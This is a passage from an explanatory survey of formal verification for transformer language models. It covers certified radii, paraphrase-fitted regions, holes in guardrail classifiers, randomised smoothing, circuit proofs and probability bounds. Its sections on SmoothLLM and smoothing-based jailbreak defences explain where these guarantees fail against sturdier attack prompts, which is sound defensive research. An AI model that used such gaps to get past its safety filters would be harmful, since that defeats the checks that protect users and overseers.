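Two papers from 2026 suggest ways around this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues keep the division and bound its result directly. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalised vector with d entries has a mean of zero and its squares add up to at most d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. For GPT-2 small, that is about 28. This bound holds even when the bounds on the standard deviation are useless. It is too loose to prove much alone, but it stops the error from growing without limit.

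*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead removes normalisation from a trained model of GPT-2's size. Somani replaced all 25 normalisation layers with fixed scalings while training continued for 5,000 steps, then merged the scalings into the neighbouring weights. This raised the prediction loss by 0.0087, an increase of less than 1 percent in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. His model also used simpler functions in place of softmax and the usual activation. Together, the changes raised perplexity by about 7 percent compared with an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data. Developers who wanted a verifiable model could probably accept an increase of that size.

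The restriction to encoders is harder to remove. An encoder that classifies sentiment into two classes produces one answer, so the verifier has to bound only one margin. A text generator chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, adds its choice to the input and runs again. To prove that a 100-token reply stays the same, a verifier would need 100 successful proofs, each with an input one token longer than the last. If each proof succeeded independently with probability 0.9, all 100 would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Chatbots also usually sample their tokens at random, so there is no single reply for the verifier to prove unchanged.

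Sentence length trades off with the number of words allowed to change. Most proofs for text models allow one or two changed words in a sentence of up to a few dozen words. The GPT-2 tests let every token change, but they use eight tokens and a very small radius. DeepT allowed synonyms at every position of long sentences, but in models far smaller than GPT-2.

### Does the ball contain any sentences?

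A certified radius is useful for language only if real changes of wording fall inside it. The radii that Zhang, Huang and colleagues certify for GPT-2 are too small for that. They calculate that these radii, 0.001 to 0.002, are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the original is the only text among the infinitely many inputs the proof covers.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a small classifier that is not a transformer. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. At 0.001 the ball reached the closest synonyms, and at 0.005 it overlapped with synonyms more broadly. These distances depend on the embedding, so the numbers don't apply to other models.

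Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. They measure it by verifiability, the share of regions for which the proof succeeds, and generalisability, how well the verified regions capture new sentences with the same meaning. With balls or cubes, improving one makes the other worse. Small regions are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences, and the proof tends to fail when the regions are large enough to contain more.

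Their remedy is to build the region from sentences:

1. Take a sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by rephrasing the whole sentence.
2. Turn all of them into vectors.
3. Enclose the vectors in a box, and rotate the box to fit them closely.

The rotation matters because the vectors often spread along a direction slanted relative to the axes. Suppose they fall in a strip 1.4 long and 0.1 wide along the diagonal of a plane. An upright box around the strip has an area of a little over 1, while a rotated box has an area of 0.14. In hundreds of dimensions the difference can be much larger. A verifier can handle a rotated box easily by treating the rotation as an extra linear layer at the start of the network.

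In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, these regions were more verifiable and more generalisable than the purely geometric ones. Part of the gain came from their suitable size and part from their better shape. Training the classifier on the worst points within such regions further improved verifiability without reducing generalisability.

This is a good answer to the objection that the region is empty, but as in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, the proof covers only a small classifier that reads sentence vectors, not the language model that produces them. Mistakes by the language model can also put sentences with the wrong meaning into a region. For example, one classifier had to recognise people asking whether they were talking to a human. An automatic rephrasing turned one such question into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If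 the vector for that sentence lies in the verified region, the classifier is proven to misclassify it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues show that a fitted region can pass through part of a transformer. They built the region from the average of five equal-length paraphrases and each paraphrase's difference from that average. It was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball. For BERT-tiny, a small pretrained model, they still proved that some positions in the first layer kept their main attention target across the whole region. They report this only for attention in that layer, not for the model's final answer.

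### Fitted regions in an eight-billion-parameter model

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied fitted regions to guardrail classifiers, which screen messages for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one, enclosed the resulting internal vectors in rotated boxes, and checked whether the classifier flags every point in a box.

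This question involves only the classifier's last step, which multiplies the vector by a row of weights and compares the result with a threshold. The interval formula for one linear neuron therefore gives the smallest score over a box. Computing it takes almost no time, however large the model that produces the vector is. A proof would cover the few thousand weights in this last step but none of the eight billion in that model.

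Every set of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they cannot turn the points back into text, and perhaps no text produces them. The objection about empty regions therefore applies here too. On unseen data, the single box for Llama-3.1-8B captured only 23 percent of toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

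### Which properties can be written down?

A verifier needs a precise requirement, and for generated text that is often missing. Kezins and colleagues note that "harmful behaviour" has no natural specification. Wadhwa and colleagues add that even the security of a piece of code is undecidable in general. What one can write down falls roughly into these groups:

- **Stability:** the next token stays the same when the input changes slightly.
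- **Form:** the reply is valid code, or a value follows every key.
- **Forbidden content that a program can detect:** the reply contains no item from a list of private email addresses.
- **Internal behaviour:** a given attention head keeps looking at the same token.
- **A verdict by another program:** a code scanner or a toxicity classifier accepts the reply.

The last group covers the questions people care about most, but the guarantee is only as good as the other program. If a toxicity classifier misses an insult, a reply that provably passes the classifier can still contain that insult. Properties such as honesty or helpfulness currently have no better definition than a judgment by a person or another model.

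### Weaker guarantees for larger models

Several methods avoid carrying bounds through the whole network. They reach larger models by guaranteeing less:

| Method | What it guarantees | Largest model reached |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | A vote over noisy copies of the input stays the same within a computed radius, with high statistical confidence | No size limit in principle; applicable to closed models |
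| Circuit proofs | A small part of the model behaves as specified on a stated set of inputs | A rebuilt model of GPT-2's size |
| Bounds on output probabilities | The chance that a reply to one prompt passes a check lies between two numbers | 70 billion parameters |

**Randomised smoothing** runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the input moves a little, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the votes can change only slightly. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, if the winning class receives a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

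σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here p must be above one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a safe lower limit from samples, and the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence such as 99.9 percent. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original model.

Randomized smoothing only runs the model, so it works with any architecture, and neither softmax nor depth loosens the certified radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the most scalable certification method, but says it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. The paper reduces that number and certifies models that answer questions about images, though only against changes to the image.

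Text is harder because one cannot add Gaussian noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes this point and argues for certificates designed for discrete text. Adding the noise to embeddings instead brings back the embedding gap. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tries to narrow that gap by replacing the ball with an ellipsoid fitted to changes that preserve meaning.

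SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Its guarantee depends on how easily these changes break an attack. If an attack fails on each altered copy with probability 0.8, independently, a majority vote over 11 copies defeats it 98.8 percent of the time. If that probability is only 0.4, the vote defeats it just 25 percent of the time, which is worse than using one altered copy. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change, which rarely holds. The paper instead uses a failure probability measured on known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it doesn't cover sturdier prompts that an attacker might design.

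*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a related defence for any language model, including those available only through a company's interface.

**Circuit proofs** start from an understanding of how a model does a task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Somani applies the approach to a GPT-2-sized model for one narrow task, choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark.

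His circuit has one feed-forward block and one attention head. He replaced the head's learned attention with a short program that picks positions by simple rules, then adjusted only the weights that carry the head's output. Using exact fractions, he proved that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts and that every connection in it is necessary for at least one of them. He also proved that its choice stays the same if each entry of the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds.

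Much of this concerns a model that he built to verify. He makes no claim about the original GPT-2, other prompts or the rest of the vocabulary, and a solver found a counterexample outside the list. One could also check that the circuit answers all 1,280 prompts correctly by running it on each one. The proof adds exact arithmetic and the robustness result, which covers infinitely many internal vectors.

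The model also has other ways of doing the task besides the circuit. Before the replacement, Somani switched off the two attention heads he had first selected, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A proof about the circuit therefore doesn't explain everything the full model does. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts used all 144 attention heads. If that is typical, small circuits with exact guarantees may be rare in ordinary models.

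BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes **bounds on output probabilities** for one prompt, covering every possible reply. Bound propagation instead covers many inputs for a fixed output. BEAVER builds a tree of replies, with one token per branch. At each step it extends the most probable unfinished reply by running the model once, which gives the probability of every next token. A separate program checks each complete reply.

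Suppose completed replies with a total probability of 0.60 have passed the check, replies with a total of 0.25 have failed, and the remaining 0.15 is undecided. The chance that a random reply passes is then between 0.60 and 0.75. These limits are valid at every step of the search and can only tighten. If a developer requires at least 0.9, the upper limit of 0.75 already proves that the prompt is risky, so the search can stop.

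Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on private data, insecure code and toxic language. Using BEAVER, they proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as they did using a sampling method with the same budget. They also drew prompts at random from a set of adversarial contexts and found, with 95 percent confidence, that for every model and task at least 42 percent of the set was risky.

The method should work best when replies are short or predictable. If the likeliest token at each step has a probability of 0.9, the likeliest 100-token reply has a probability of 0.00003, and the search would have to finish a huge number of replies to narrow the range. A result for one prompt also guarantees nothing about the same request in different words. Still, of the methods here, this one gives sound results for the largest unmodified models, because it runs the network exactly as a user would and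 doesn't have to bound its internal computations.
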